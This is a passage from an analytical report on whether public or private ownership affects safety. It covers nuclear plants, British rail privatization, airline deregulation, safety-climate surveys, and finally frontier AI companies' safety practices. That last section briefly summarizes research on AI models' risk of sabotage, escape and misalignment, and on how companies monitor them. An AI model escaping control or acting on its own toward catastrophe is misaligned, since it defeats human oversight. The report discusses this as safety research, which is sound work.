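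*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the sold reactors with those that utilities kept, allowing for differences in size and technology. After the sales, unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, the regulator's more serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The estimates were imprecise because unsafe events are rare, but their direction stayed the same under different statistical models.

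Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that the sold reactors became about 10 percent more productive, mainly because they had fewer and shorter outages. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) suggested that the new owners had managed and maintained their plants better because shutdowns were so expensive. A reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money on every idle day. The contractor Hart and colleagues described could ignore the harm from its cost-cutting, but many of the faults that threaten the public at a nuclear plant also stop the owner from selling electricity.

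The evidence that safety improved is weaker than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research, and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was statistically insignificant when they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) published a reply, but the dependence on those years is a problem for her explanation that the new owners' incentives made the plants safer. Half of the sales had happened by 2001, so the difference should have been visible well before 2008. Lei and Tsai did not find that safety got worse. It is reasonable to conclude that the sales did no detectable harm and that their benefit to safety is unproven.

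Even a solid improvement would have been hard to attribute to the profit motive, because ownership was also consolidating. Most owners had only one or two reactors before deregulation, but the buyers were assembling fleets, and the three largest companies soon controlled more than a third of US nuclear capacity. Any owner of many reactors, public or private, can move experienced staff between plants and apply what it learns at one to the others.

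Most of the sellers were private utilities, so this was also not a transfer from the state, and the government-owned plants were in the comparison group. The study is therefore more informative about the switch from cost-plus to market prices than about public ownership, and it is a better parallel to NASA's change of contracts than to a privatization.

*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) extended the work on productivity to nearly all the world's reactors, in 38 countries. Restructuring was associated with large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, and small gains or none elsewhere. Although reliability is not the same as safety, similar reforms had such different effects under different institutions that findings from American plants may not apply in other countries.

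### Minor events as stand-ins for disasters

Hausman counted fires and malfunctions because there were no meltdowns to count. As with Dragon's crewed flights, a record without severe accidents is weak evidence of safety. If each of fifty sold reactors had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a severe accident each year, the chance of at least one such accident in ten years would be about 5 percent. Doubling the annual risk would raise that chance only to about 10 percent.

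Minor events are useful substitutes for disasters in statistical studies if they share causes with disasters or help to bring them about. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) makes this case for unplanned outages at nuclear plants. Most of these outages begin with an emergency shutdown of the reactor, which puts extreme stress on the equipment and so raises the risk of a serious accident.

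The substitution can mislead when the number of reports depends on how willing people are to make them, as with the Tennessee prisons' injury figures. Evans's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (OECD, 2010) quotes a warning from Elvik, who reviewed studies of transport deregulation, that a high number of reported incidents may be a sign of concern for safety rather than of danger.

Counts of minor events can mislead as a measure of safety when owners have another reason to reduce those events. An independent power producer loses money each time a reactor stops. It may respond by maintaining the reactor better, which makes it safer, or by keeping it running when a cautious operator would have stopped to investigate. Both would lower the count of shutdowns. Hausman acknowledged that her result depends on a regulator strong enough to close a plant it considers unsafe, and that the result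 might not hold at a plant close to retirement, whose owner has little future profit to protect. She also gave limited liability, Shavell's concern, as a reason why plants will always need strict regulation.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American utilities also have their own inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a nonprofit that they set up after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and that they pay for. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the Navy's first nuclear submarine, and he recruited many other veterans of the nuclear navy. The institute's teams visit each plant, compare it with the best in the industry, and report to the company's chief executive. When something goes wrong at one plant, the institute sends an account of it to all the others.

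Competitors accept this because an accident at one reactor could bring new rules or public opposition that would close the rest. Every owner therefore wants the worst plant to improve. Owners also have a financial reason to seek good ratings from the institute, because the industry's mutual insurer takes them into account. The ratings partly solve the problem Shavell described, in which the insurer can't see how careful the firm is.

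This is one of the clearest cases of a state program's practices reaching private companies. People who had worked under the Navy's standards brought them to the companies, and a shared institute maintained the standards after those people retired. The institute may also explain why a change of owner made so little difference. It and the federal regulator inspected sold and unsold plants alike, so the new owners could change their accounting much more freely than their operating routines.

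Difference-in-differences can't test this explanation, because there were no American plants outside the institute to compare with. There is some evidence that outside scrutiny matters. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that US reactors whose operating licenses took longer to review had fewer reportable safety events once they were running, after controlling for many other differences. The long reviews might have exposed faults, or they might have delayed some reactors until their designers had learned from earlier ones. Either way, the study is about government review rather than the institute.

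### British Rail and its successors

From April 1994 the British government divided British Rail, which had run both the track and the trains, into about 100 organizations and privatized them. Railtrack took over the track and signals and hired contractors to maintain them, while other companies owned or ran the trains. Critics feared that safety information would get lost between so many firms.

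Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, analyzed almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003, together with the most important nonfatal train accidents. The whole network changed hands, so there were no unprivatized lines to serve as a comparison group. He used British Rail's own trend instead. His model gives the expected number of accidents in year t as:

λₜ = a × kₜ × e^(bt)

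Here kₜ is the distance trains ran that year, a sets the general level of risk, and b is the yearly trend. For fatal collisions and derailments under British Rail, b was −5.0 percent a year. Evans extended the trend past 1994 and compared it with what happened.

| After privatization, to 2003 | Expected | Actual | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a person struck by a train | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) |
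| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 | −15.5 (11.4) |
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) |
| Deaths in those collisions, derailments and overruns | 39.6 | 59 | +19.4 (28.9) |
| Significant train accidents, mostly nonfatal | 1,146 | 915 | −231 (55) |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference of at least about twice its standard error. By that test, accidents to individuals and significant train accidents were clearly below the trend. Deaths in train crashes were above it because a collision at Ladbroke Grove in west London killed 31 people in October 1999, but the excess could easily be due to chance.

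This is good evidence that privatization did not make the railway much more dangerous overall, but it is weaker evidence about the train crashes that people feared most. There were nine such accidents against an expected 10.8, and both numbers are so uncertain that the true rate after privatization could have been anywhere from a third of the rate expected under British Rail to slightly more than double it. The comparison also depends on a guess about how British Rail would have performed. Evans made the comparison demanding by assuming that British Rail would have kept improving at the same pace, and he did not claim that privatization had made the railway safer.

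The result was similar for Japan's national railway, which was privatized in 1987. Its successor companies had 331 train accidents in 20 years, compared with the 452 expected from the trend before privatization. The difference of 121 has a standard error of 70, which puts it just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Leaving out the very safe high-speed lines did not change the conclusion.

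Evans also did the Japanese study and wrote the OECD report. He wrote the only railway study found in the 2007 search and one of the two in Elvik's review, so the findings of these reviews match his partly because they are based on his work.

### The Hatfield derailment

On October 17, 2000, an express from London to Leeds derailed at about 115 miles per hour near Hatfield when a rail shattered under it. Four people died and more than 70 were hurt. Repeated loading by train wheels had filled the rail with fine cracks, a kind of damage called rolling contact fatigue. Engineers already knew the rail was defective, but Hazell writes in *Rail Engineer* that they had postponed replacing it without taking any other precaution.

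The official inquiry blamed the maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, and blamed Railtrack for failing to supervise it. Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* puts more of the blame on how the government divided the industry. British Rail's departments had shared a research center, which had studied this type of cracking in the 1970s. Railtrack passed much of its engineering knowledge to contractors. The job description for one of its quality managers asked for excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety, but the manager told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety".

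Each contractor also kept its own records of rail defects. On the night of the accident, engineers had to search through them one by one to find out how widespread the cracking was. High-reliability theory would predict this loss when experienced staff leave. Kemp also points out that British Rail had never managed the contact between wheel and rail especially well, and never mentioned this type of fatigue in its specifications for new trains.

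Government figures in Hansard (2001), the record of the British Parliament, show that rail breaks on Railtrack's network rose from 752 in 1995–96 to 952 in 1998–99. Fatal train accidents stayed close to British Rail's falling trend over the same years, so the rail breaks, though more minor events, were the better warning sign. But Railway Gazette reported that breaks per train-mile had been increasing since 1989, five years before privatization, so Railtrack inherited the problem and then let it grow.

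A safety inspectorate and a separate economic regulator oversaw Railtrack. The inspectorate served the company with 79 enforcement notices between April 1994 and December 2000. By the end of that period, the economic regulator had told Railtrack that it regarded the excessive number of broken rails as prima facie evidence of a breach of the company's license, according to Hansard (2000). The regulator was badly placed to act sooner because, as the National Audit Office's *Ensuring that Railtrack maintain and renew the railway network* found, it had never agreed with Railtrack what work the company would do between 1995 and 2001, and so had trouble establishing whether Railtrack was looking after the network properly.

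The journalist Christian Wolmar has argued that neither Hatfield nor Ladbroke Grove would have happened under British Rail. Evans accepts that this is plausible, but replies that British Rail, had it continued, might have had other accidents that we can't know about. He is right that two crashes can't settle how privatization affected the accident rate. But Kemp gives convincing evidence that Railtrack had lost the ability to understand its own track, which Evans's trend lines can't show.

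### The track returns to public control

Railtrack went bankrupt after Hatfield, and Network Rail replaced it in 2002. Network Rail answered to the government but was officially private until September 2014, when statisticians reclassified it as part of the public sector (National Audit Office, 2015). It also took maintenance back from contractors, and about 16,000 maintenance staff had transferred to it by July 2004, according to the European Services Strategy Unit's *Network Rail takes over outsourced rail maintenance*.

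Broken rails fell to 68 in 2021–22, less than a tenth of their peak. The fall began while Railtrack was still in charge, so public control cannot explain all of it. Breaks dropped from 919 in 1999–2000 to a provisional 618 in 2000–01. After Hatfield, Railtrack replaced a lot of rail and bought machines that grind away small cracks before they spread. Network Rail continued this work and added a national database of defects and better ultrasonic testing. It also had far more money, because the government roughly tripled its subsidy to the railway. A private company with the same subsidy might have done as well, although it would have had less reason to bring 16,000 people back into one organization.

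Evans later found no fatal collisions, derailments or overruns in the 12 calendar years from 2008 through 2019. If British Rail's trend had continued, with no growth in traffic, there would have been about six. In those years a publicly controlled company ran the track and mostly private companies ran the trains, so the record is not clear evidence for either side of the privatization debate. Much of the improvement came from a new device that automatically brakes trains that are about to pass a red signal, a mistake that had caused about four fatal accidents a decade.

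Two fatal train accidents have followed, in 2020 and 2024. The *Annual Health and Safety Report* from RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, recorded 306 signals passed at danger in 2024–25, 6 percent more than the year before. The government is now taking passenger operators back into public ownership as well. Because the operators are transferring at different times, researchers could compare those that have transferred with those still waiting, which was impossible in 1994. Signals passed at danger would be the obvious measure, as long as reporting habits don't change with the owner.

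### Airlines, railroads and money

The US government never owned the airlines, but until 1978 it controlled their fares and routes. When Congress ended those controls, critics expected competition to reduce spending on maintenance and training. Elvik reviewed 25 studies of deregulation in all forms of transport, 10 of them on aviation, and concluded that deregulation did not appear to have made transport less safe. Like Evans, most of the researchers assumed that earlier trends would otherwise have continued.

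That average may hide differences between strong and weak companies. The economist Nancy Rose found in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, and that the link was clearest among smaller carriers. Her result is consistent with Shavell's argument that firms with little to lose take less care, but it does not prove that a shortage of money makes an airline dangerous, because bad management could cause both losses and accidents.

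American railroads had a similar experience, though they were privately owned throughout. In the 1960s, regulated prices and competition from trucks left many of them short of money. According to the OECD report, the economist Ian Savage found that they stopped investing in their track while running heavier freight cars, and derailments caused by broken rails rose sharply. After Congress deregulated their prices in 1980, profits recovered and deaths fell among staff and at road crossings. But Congress had also strengthened the federal safety regulator during the 1970s and paid for better crossings. Savage thought higher profits made the investment possible and the regulator made sure it happened.

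Safety seems to be at risk when an owner is short of money, whether the owner is public or private. Britain's record on broken rails fits this pattern, since the track improved most when the subsidy rose. So does the Army's flight-data monitoring, which the Army never funded.

### When governments regulate governments

Regulators usually deter private firms more than they deter public bodies. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compared how well public and private organizations obeyed two US environmental laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. The public organizations broke the rules significantly more often and were less likely to be penalized when they did.

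Their explanation is that regulation relies on threats that work poorly against a government. A fine on a city's water department comes out of the city's own budget, and no regulator will put the city out of business. Raising water bills to pay for repairs may make the mayor lose an election, so complaining to politicians about the regulator can be easier than complying.

The main weakness of such a comparison is that nobody assigned the owners at random. A town may run its own water supply because the pipes are old and the customers poor, so no company wants the business. Such a plant might break more rules whoever owned it, but that would not explain why regulators penalize public plants less often. The result casts doubt on Hart and colleagues' assumption that a public owner takes harm into account, at least where the harm falls on people with little influence over the budget.

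### Mature industries and young technologies

These studies give little support to the idea that private ownership in itself makes a dangerous industry less safe than public ownership. The estimated effects of private ownership on safety are mostly close to zero or slightly positive, which is roughly what Perrow would have expected. The data are too thin, however, to rule out a large change in the risk of a catastrophe. Finances and outside inspection appear to matter more than ownership.

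In nearly every case, however, a government safety regulator existed before the change and remained after it. Britain's Railway Inspectorate grew from about 35 staff in the 1980s to about 70 on the eve of privatization, partly because officials were preparing for it. American regulators also gained resources when Congress deregulated trucking, aviation and railroads. The studies therefore measure what happens when ownership changes and inspection continues or grows. They can't show what happens when a technology reaches private firms before it has an inspector, as commercial software did.

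The new owners also took over equipment that others had designed and run for decades. An independent power producer, for example, had to operate a reactor well but did not have to design one. Starliner, SpaceShipTwo and the 737 MAX failed mainly because engineers misjudged how a new design would behave, and none of these studies measures how well companies make such judgments. Nuclear power was much less orderly in its early years. Benson calculates that the world's reactors produced only 62 percent of their potential output in the 1970s, when regulators were still discovering safety problems and rewriting the rules to deal with them.

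Small failures are also expensive in a mature industry. A malfunction shuts down the reactor and a cracked rail slows the trains, so owners have a reason to prevent minor events even if they never think about disasters. With a young technology, a close call may cost the company nothing, particularly if no regulator can order it to stop. Evans needed 27 years of consistent accident records to estimate how British Rail would have performed without privatization, and private spaceflight has no comparable records.

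## Surveys of staff and whether their answers predict accidents

A company that has just taken over a young technology may have had no accidents to count, but researchers can ask its staff whether their managers put safety ahead of the schedule. A survey takes only weeks, but the answers are useful as a warning only if they correlate with later accidents.

### How answers become a score

Most surveys list statements and ask people how far they agree. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Staff at US nuclear plants rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) or chose "do not know". The researchers began with 110 statements and kept 60 after removing those that people skipped or that repeated others. The 60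 covered nine topics, including management commitment, training and willingness to raise concerns.

Long questionnaires discourage people from responding. The FAA's safety office wrote more than 80 questions for its 2023 staff survey but gave each person a random 20, which took less than eight minutes on average to answer, according to the National Academies.

A site's score is usually the average of its staff's answers, which can hide disagreement among them. Suppose ten people at one plant all rate their agreement with a statement at 5, while at another plant five people answer 7 and five answer 3. Both plants average 5, but half the staff at the second plant disagree with the statement. Some researchers therefore calculate the share of "problematic" answers, those that suggest safety is not the top priority.

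Averaging makes sense only if people at the same site tend to agree. Researchers check this with two statistics. ICC(1) is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from differences between sites. ICC(2) is the reliability of a site's average when k people reply:

ICC(2) = k × ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

The variance figures that Morrow and colleagues published imply an ICC(1) of about 0.056, so about 94 percent of the variation was between people at the same plant. With 46 replies, the average number per plant, the reliability of a plant's mean score, ICC(2), is 0.73, just above the usual minimum of 0.70. With ten replies it would be 0.37, too low to judge the plant by.

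Researchers usually say these surveys measure safety climate, meaning employees' current perceptions of safety policies, procedures and practices. Culture, in Schein's sense, also includes assumptions that people no longer notice and so can't report in a survey. Climate can change quickly. In a randomized experiment, Zohar and Polachek (2014) gave one group of supervisors two feedback sessions on how they talked to their workers about safety and productivity. Questionnaires before and after the 12-week program showed significant changes in safety climate and behavior, though two sessions are unlikely to have changed anyone's deepest assumptions. A new owner might keep its survey scores up by coaching supervisors while cutting the maintenance budget.

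### Naval aviators, hospital staff and NASA

*Differences in Safety Climate between Hospital Personnel and Naval Aviators* (Gaba, Singer and colleagues, 2003) compared answers to 23 similar questions from staff at 15 hospitals and from naval aviators in 226 squadrons. Problematic answers made up 5.6 percent of the aviators' responses, 17.5 percent of the hospital staff's, and 20.9 percent of those from staff in emergency departments, operating rooms and other high-hazard areas.

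This result is weak evidence about the effect of state ownership, because the Navy differs from hospitals in other ways. Aviators who ignore a hazard may die, whereas hospital staff who do so usually harm a patient. Aviators may also be more inclined to give the answers their commanders want. It is also unclear whether formal safety programs explain the Navy's good scores. *Leadership and Safety Climate*, a thesis that used answers from 20,000 people in F/A-18 squadrons, found little correlation between the Navy's methods for reducing accidents and improvements in safety climate.

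In 2004, after the Columbia board had blamed NASA's culture, the consultancy BST surveyed employees at all 11 NASA locations, and 45.2 percent replied. The consultants described the results in ISHN, a workplace safety magazine. NASA scored well on most of the nine scales compared with other organizations in BST's database. Its lowest scores were for upward communication about safety and for whether staff thought the organization cared about them. In interviews with more than 120 people, the consultants heard about obstacles to speaking up.

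NASA lost a crew partly because of its culture and still scored well against other employers. Most of those employers may have been worse, but few had to decide whether a spacecraft was fit to fly, so NASA may have needed much better communication than they did. The low score for upward communication fits the engineers' failed requests for photographs of Columbia's wing. However, the consultants had reviewed earlier work on NASA before they drew their conclusions, and they later helped change its culture, so this was not an independent test of the survey. The survey also went to NASA's own employees, so it seems to have missed the contractors who ran most Shuttle operations.

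### Survey scores and nuclear plant performance

In the summer of 2010, Morrow and colleagues invited 6,333 people to take a survey at 63 plant sites, 97 percent of those operating in the United States, and got 2,876 usable replies. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011. The table shows some of the correlations, which can run from −1 to 1. A negative number means that plants with better scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

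| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Faults that inspectors linked to a wider weakness | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events due to human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Electricity lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Accidents that injured workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

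Thirteen of the 22 correlations with the overall score were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Some of the measures overlap, but the scores clearly contain some information about how a plant performs.

The survey answers predict the next year's shutdowns only weakly. A correlation of −0.27 means that the survey accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in shutdowns. If both measures followed a bell curve, a plant in the worse half on the survey would have a 59 percent chance of also being in the worse half for shutdowns, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

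The correlation with inspectors' findings is weaker evidence than it looks. An inspector who links a fault to a wider weakness is also judging the plant's culture, so the correlation partly shows that inspectors and staff agree about that culture. Shutdowns are better evidence because they don't depend on an inspector's opinion.

The survey covered nearly all the reactors in earlier studies of the effect of selling plants to independent power producers. Morrow and colleagues did not compare scores by type of owner, and they had no survey from before the sales.

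### Scores before and after accidents

Staff who answer a survey after a bad year may give low scores because of the accidents they have just seen. The scores would then correlate with accidents without predicting them. For example, *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* covers 17,627 people in 275 US fire departments. Each extra point for supervisors' support for safety was associated with 5 percent lower odds of injury, but the injuries had happened in the 12 months before the survey.

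Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, pooled earlier studies to compare how a group's safety climate score correlates with injuries before and after the survey. The correlation was −0.29 for past injuries and −0.24 for later ones. These estimates came from only 10 and 11 samples, and their margins of error overlap so much that neither correlation is clearly stronger. An earlier analysis by the psychologist Sharon Clarke found a stronger correlation for later injuries (−0.33) than for past ones (−0.22). Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, found a stronger correlation of −0.39 between a group's climate and its safety outcomes, but they did not separate injuries before the survey from those after it.

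Climate scores therefore probably predict later injuries, but only modestly. Beus and colleagues found that the correlation shrank the longer researchers counted injuries after a survey. Of the topics in the surveys, staff's view of management's commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor.

Beus and colleagues cite a federal audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. A workplace where people are afraid to report may have a low climate score and few recorded injuries, which would make the survey seem worse at predicting injuries than it is.

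### Expected answers and rare disasters

Staff may also give the answer they think they should. In the nuclear survey, the personal responsibility topic included the statement "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", which few people would disagree with. The topic averaged 6.54 out of 7 and was the worst of the nine topics at predicting performance. Questions about whether colleagues promptly report problems predicted performance much better, probably because people judge others more frankly than themselves.

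Many surveys have never been tested to see whether they can distinguish safer groups from less safe ones. *Measuring Safety Climate in Aviation* reviewed 23 studies of military and commercial flying and found that most had not tried to test this. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* reports that when researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory surveyed one nuclear plant, their safety culture scale failed to distinguish groups that they expected to differ.

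Even a survey that predicts injuries such as falls may not predict disasters such as explosions, because the two can have quite different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) compared answers to two of that panel's survey questions with spills, fires and property damage instead of injuries. They had answers from 7,728 employees at 62 chemical sites, and each site's incidents for the year before and the year after the survey. The best predictor was whether staff thought their site did routine housekeeping well, which had a correlation of −0.42 with moderately serious environmental incidents the following year. Answers about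 whether operators felt free to shut down equipment when a safety device failed had almost no predictive value.

For environmental incidents alone, Payne and colleagues calculated 96 correlations. Seven were statistically significant, and chance would produce about five. Four of the seven involved housekeeping, so that link may well be real, but the other three could easily be due to chance. The most serious incidents, such as those causing more than $150,000 in damage, were too rare to analyze.

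### Surveys as a warning sign

Many researchers who use surveys accept these limits. Morrow and colleagues describe a survey as one possible indicator among several, and say no established score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one. Plants already track shutdowns, errors and inspection findings, and a survey may show managers where to look before these measures get worse.

Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* describes a department at a nuclear plant that responded to an apparent problem with its culture by using a survey to start its own inquiry. The National Academies have called the numbers from such surveys "the least important aspect" of assessing culture. Using a survey to start an inquiry is sensible for an organization examining itself, but it doesn't help an outsider compare two companies. If the scores affected bonuses or contracts, managers would also have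 a reason to coach their staff on the answers.

Some supporters make stronger claims for these surveys. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019), who evaluate safety culture at nuclear sites, argue that the results may serve as an early indicator of safety performance. EFCOG, a group of US nuclear contractors, lists among the benefits of a 2023 study of a waste cleanup company that it helped "validate an accepted belief". Researchers who set out to confirm a belief may accept weak evidence for it.

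It is also unclear what managers should do about a low score. A 2022 review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, found only one randomized trial and three other controlled studies of attempts to improve safety climate or norms, and no studies of attempts to change safety culture.

### Following the same workforce

Almost no survey has followed a workforce from a state program into a commercial firm. The closest case is Avinor, the company Norway's government created to run its air traffic control. The state still owned Avinor but expected it to operate more like a business, and its managers planned to cut its control centers from four to two. Lofquist (2008) followed the change for three years in *Measuring the Effects of Strategic Change on Safety*.

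Avinor surveyed its controllers about their leaders in December 2002, before it announced the changes, and again two years later. By then it had closed one center and decided to close the one in Oslo. The average rating of top managers fell from 3.54 to 1.13 in Oslo, from 3.48 to 1.48 in Bodø and from 2.37 to 1.89 in Stavanger. But in Oslo, trust in local managers rose from 4.26 to 6.64, which a single score for the whole company could have hidden.

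Incident and accident figures did not change. *The art of measuring nothing* (Lofquist, 2010) argues that this offers little reassurance where accidents are so rare, and that managers should treat staff's falling confidence as an early warning. Norway's accident investigators also cautioned that reorganizations seldom lead to accidents until several years later. But the controllers' answers may simply have reflected anger about the closures. The repeated survey asked about leadership, not safety, and Avinor abandoned the changes in December 2005. Lofquist also disclosed having friends at the company and a spouse who worked there as a controller and had a role in its management.

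Singer, Hartmann and colleagues (2009) made a better comparison, between 69 US hospitals and 30 that the federal government runs for veterans, where staff do much the same work. But they surveyed each hospital only once, so their study can't show what happens when the owner changes.

A survey that tested the effect of commercialization directly would have to begin before the government announced the transfer, because the news would change people's answers. Outside researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly for at least five years, along with a similar group that stayed with the state, and match each person's answers over time without showing them to the employer. They should also include new recruits and keep following people who leave. A quick fall in the transferred staff's scores would suggest that new incentives were responsible, while lower scores among recruits alone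 would suggest that the culture had depended on experienced staff.

The questions should cover events as well as opinions, such as when someone last stopped work over a safety concern and how the manager reacted. Researchers could check those answers against work records and near-miss reports. Checking matters because *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, which surveyed factory workers twice, a year apart, found that a change in climate scores may not match the change in behavior. Repeating a survey after a year or more is practical. Mathisen, Tjora and colleagues studied restructuring in Norway's petroleum industry using 2007 to 2019 results from a survey run every two years.

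Finding enough sites to study is a harder problem. Researchers would need about 134 sites to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of −0.24 between survey scores and later accidents, and the United States had only about half that many operating nuclear sites in 2010. In an industry with only a few companies, researchers would have to rely mostly on how each company's answers and practices changed over time.

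## Safety practices observed at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies had to invent their safety practices or borrow them from older industries, because there was no state program to inherit them from. Governments paid for much of the early research on artificial intelligence, but private companies built the most capable models, set their own requirements and decided when to release them. Until recently, like most other software vendors, they had no safety regulator.

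### What the companies borrowed

The safety case, which failed badly on the Nimrod, is the best-documented example. Britain introduced it for its nuclear industry in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces how it reached AI. In 2024 two groups of AI researchers proposed it, largely because other dangerous industries already used it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, took it up the same year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind then included safety cases in their policies.

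Safety cases reached AI companies mainly through written documents, and Feakins and colleagues think much of the practice was lost. In aerospace, engineers build the safety argument from the first design until the system retires, and testing is one step among many. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. Some also put evidence directly under a claim without explaining why it supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues specialize in the older methods, so one would expect them to prefer those methods, but the Nimrod aircraft supports their argument because its safety case was also written after the design, in that case decades later.

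Red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, has a military history too. The Air Force's "tiger teams" were doing it by 1972, and the commercial security industry later made it routine. AI companies could therefore hire people who already knew how to do it, which may be why security is one of their stronger areas. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 companies. A company that adopted the best promise any of the 12 had made on each point would score 74 percent for preventing theft or escape of its models, but only 40 percent for preventing their misuse.

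Risk thresholds changed more when AI companies borrowed them. Airliner makers design to a numerical limit on catastrophic failures. An AI company usually sets its threshold at an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help, and specifies the safeguards a model with that ability needs. Companies rarely state how much harm they would accept. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining that amount in terms an outsider could check. Nobody knows how to calculate such a figure for an AI model, so any number a company gave might only look precise.

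Incident reporting came from aviation and computer security, and it is now moving from voluntary practice into law.

### What twelve companies promise in writing

Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the companies had all promised to publish these frameworks, which describe how they manage catastrophic risks. One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, both from 0 to 100 percent, and two more checked the results for consistency.

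Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. The table shows some practices that would be familiar to people in older industries.

| Practice | Highest score | How the twelve did |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed with a model | 75% (six companies) | 10 scored 50% or higher |
| A senior executive responsible for risk | 75% (Anthropic) | 8 scored 0% |
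| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | 7 scored 0% |
| People whose job is to challenge management | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) | 7 scored 10% or lower |
| Risk culture in daily work | 75% (NVIDIA) | 8 scored 10% or lower |
| Looking for kinds of risk nobody has listed | 10% | 9 scored 0% |
| Letting outside evaluators publish without interference | 0% | All scored 0% |

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, scored highest on risk culture because it promises to build risk awareness into engineers' daily work and to hold regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 50 percent for its compulsory training in information security, which is a narrow part of safety culture. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also scored 50 percent, partly for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Nuclear plant staff, by contrast, are asked whether safety takes priority over production.

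The scores measure only what companies wrote. xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits. Conversely, a company with good habits and a short document would score badly. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The criteria describe an ideal taken from industries with decades of practice, so low scores are unsurprising.

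The gap between companies is harder to excuse. A company that combined the best existing promises on governance would score 75 percent, while the median score is 20 percent. Banks and airlines have long had audit departments and risk officers, and appointing them requires no scientific breakthrough. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted practices that are available, though some may have done so without disclosing it.

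### What staff have said

Most evidence from inside the companies comes from people unhappy enough to speak publicly. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The same month, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the demand. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation.

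People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of the workforce, and these complaints are now more than two years old. But agreements like OpenAI's suppress the evidence that would show whether the complaints were typical. By 2025 Anthropic had promised not to use such agreements to discourage staff from raising safety concerns, and to let them report violations of its safety policy anonymously. OpenAI had a whistleblower policy, but its framework did not promise protection from retaliation.

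### Risk reports and METR's reviews

Since 2025, outsiders have been able to check some of the companies' own conclusions. Anthropic began with a voluntary pilot that October. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concludes that there is a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

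In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. Earlier that year, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had also studied the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

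Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) closely resembles a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. These cover how the company trained its models and how it monitors its own staff's use of them, which partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases cover only release. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

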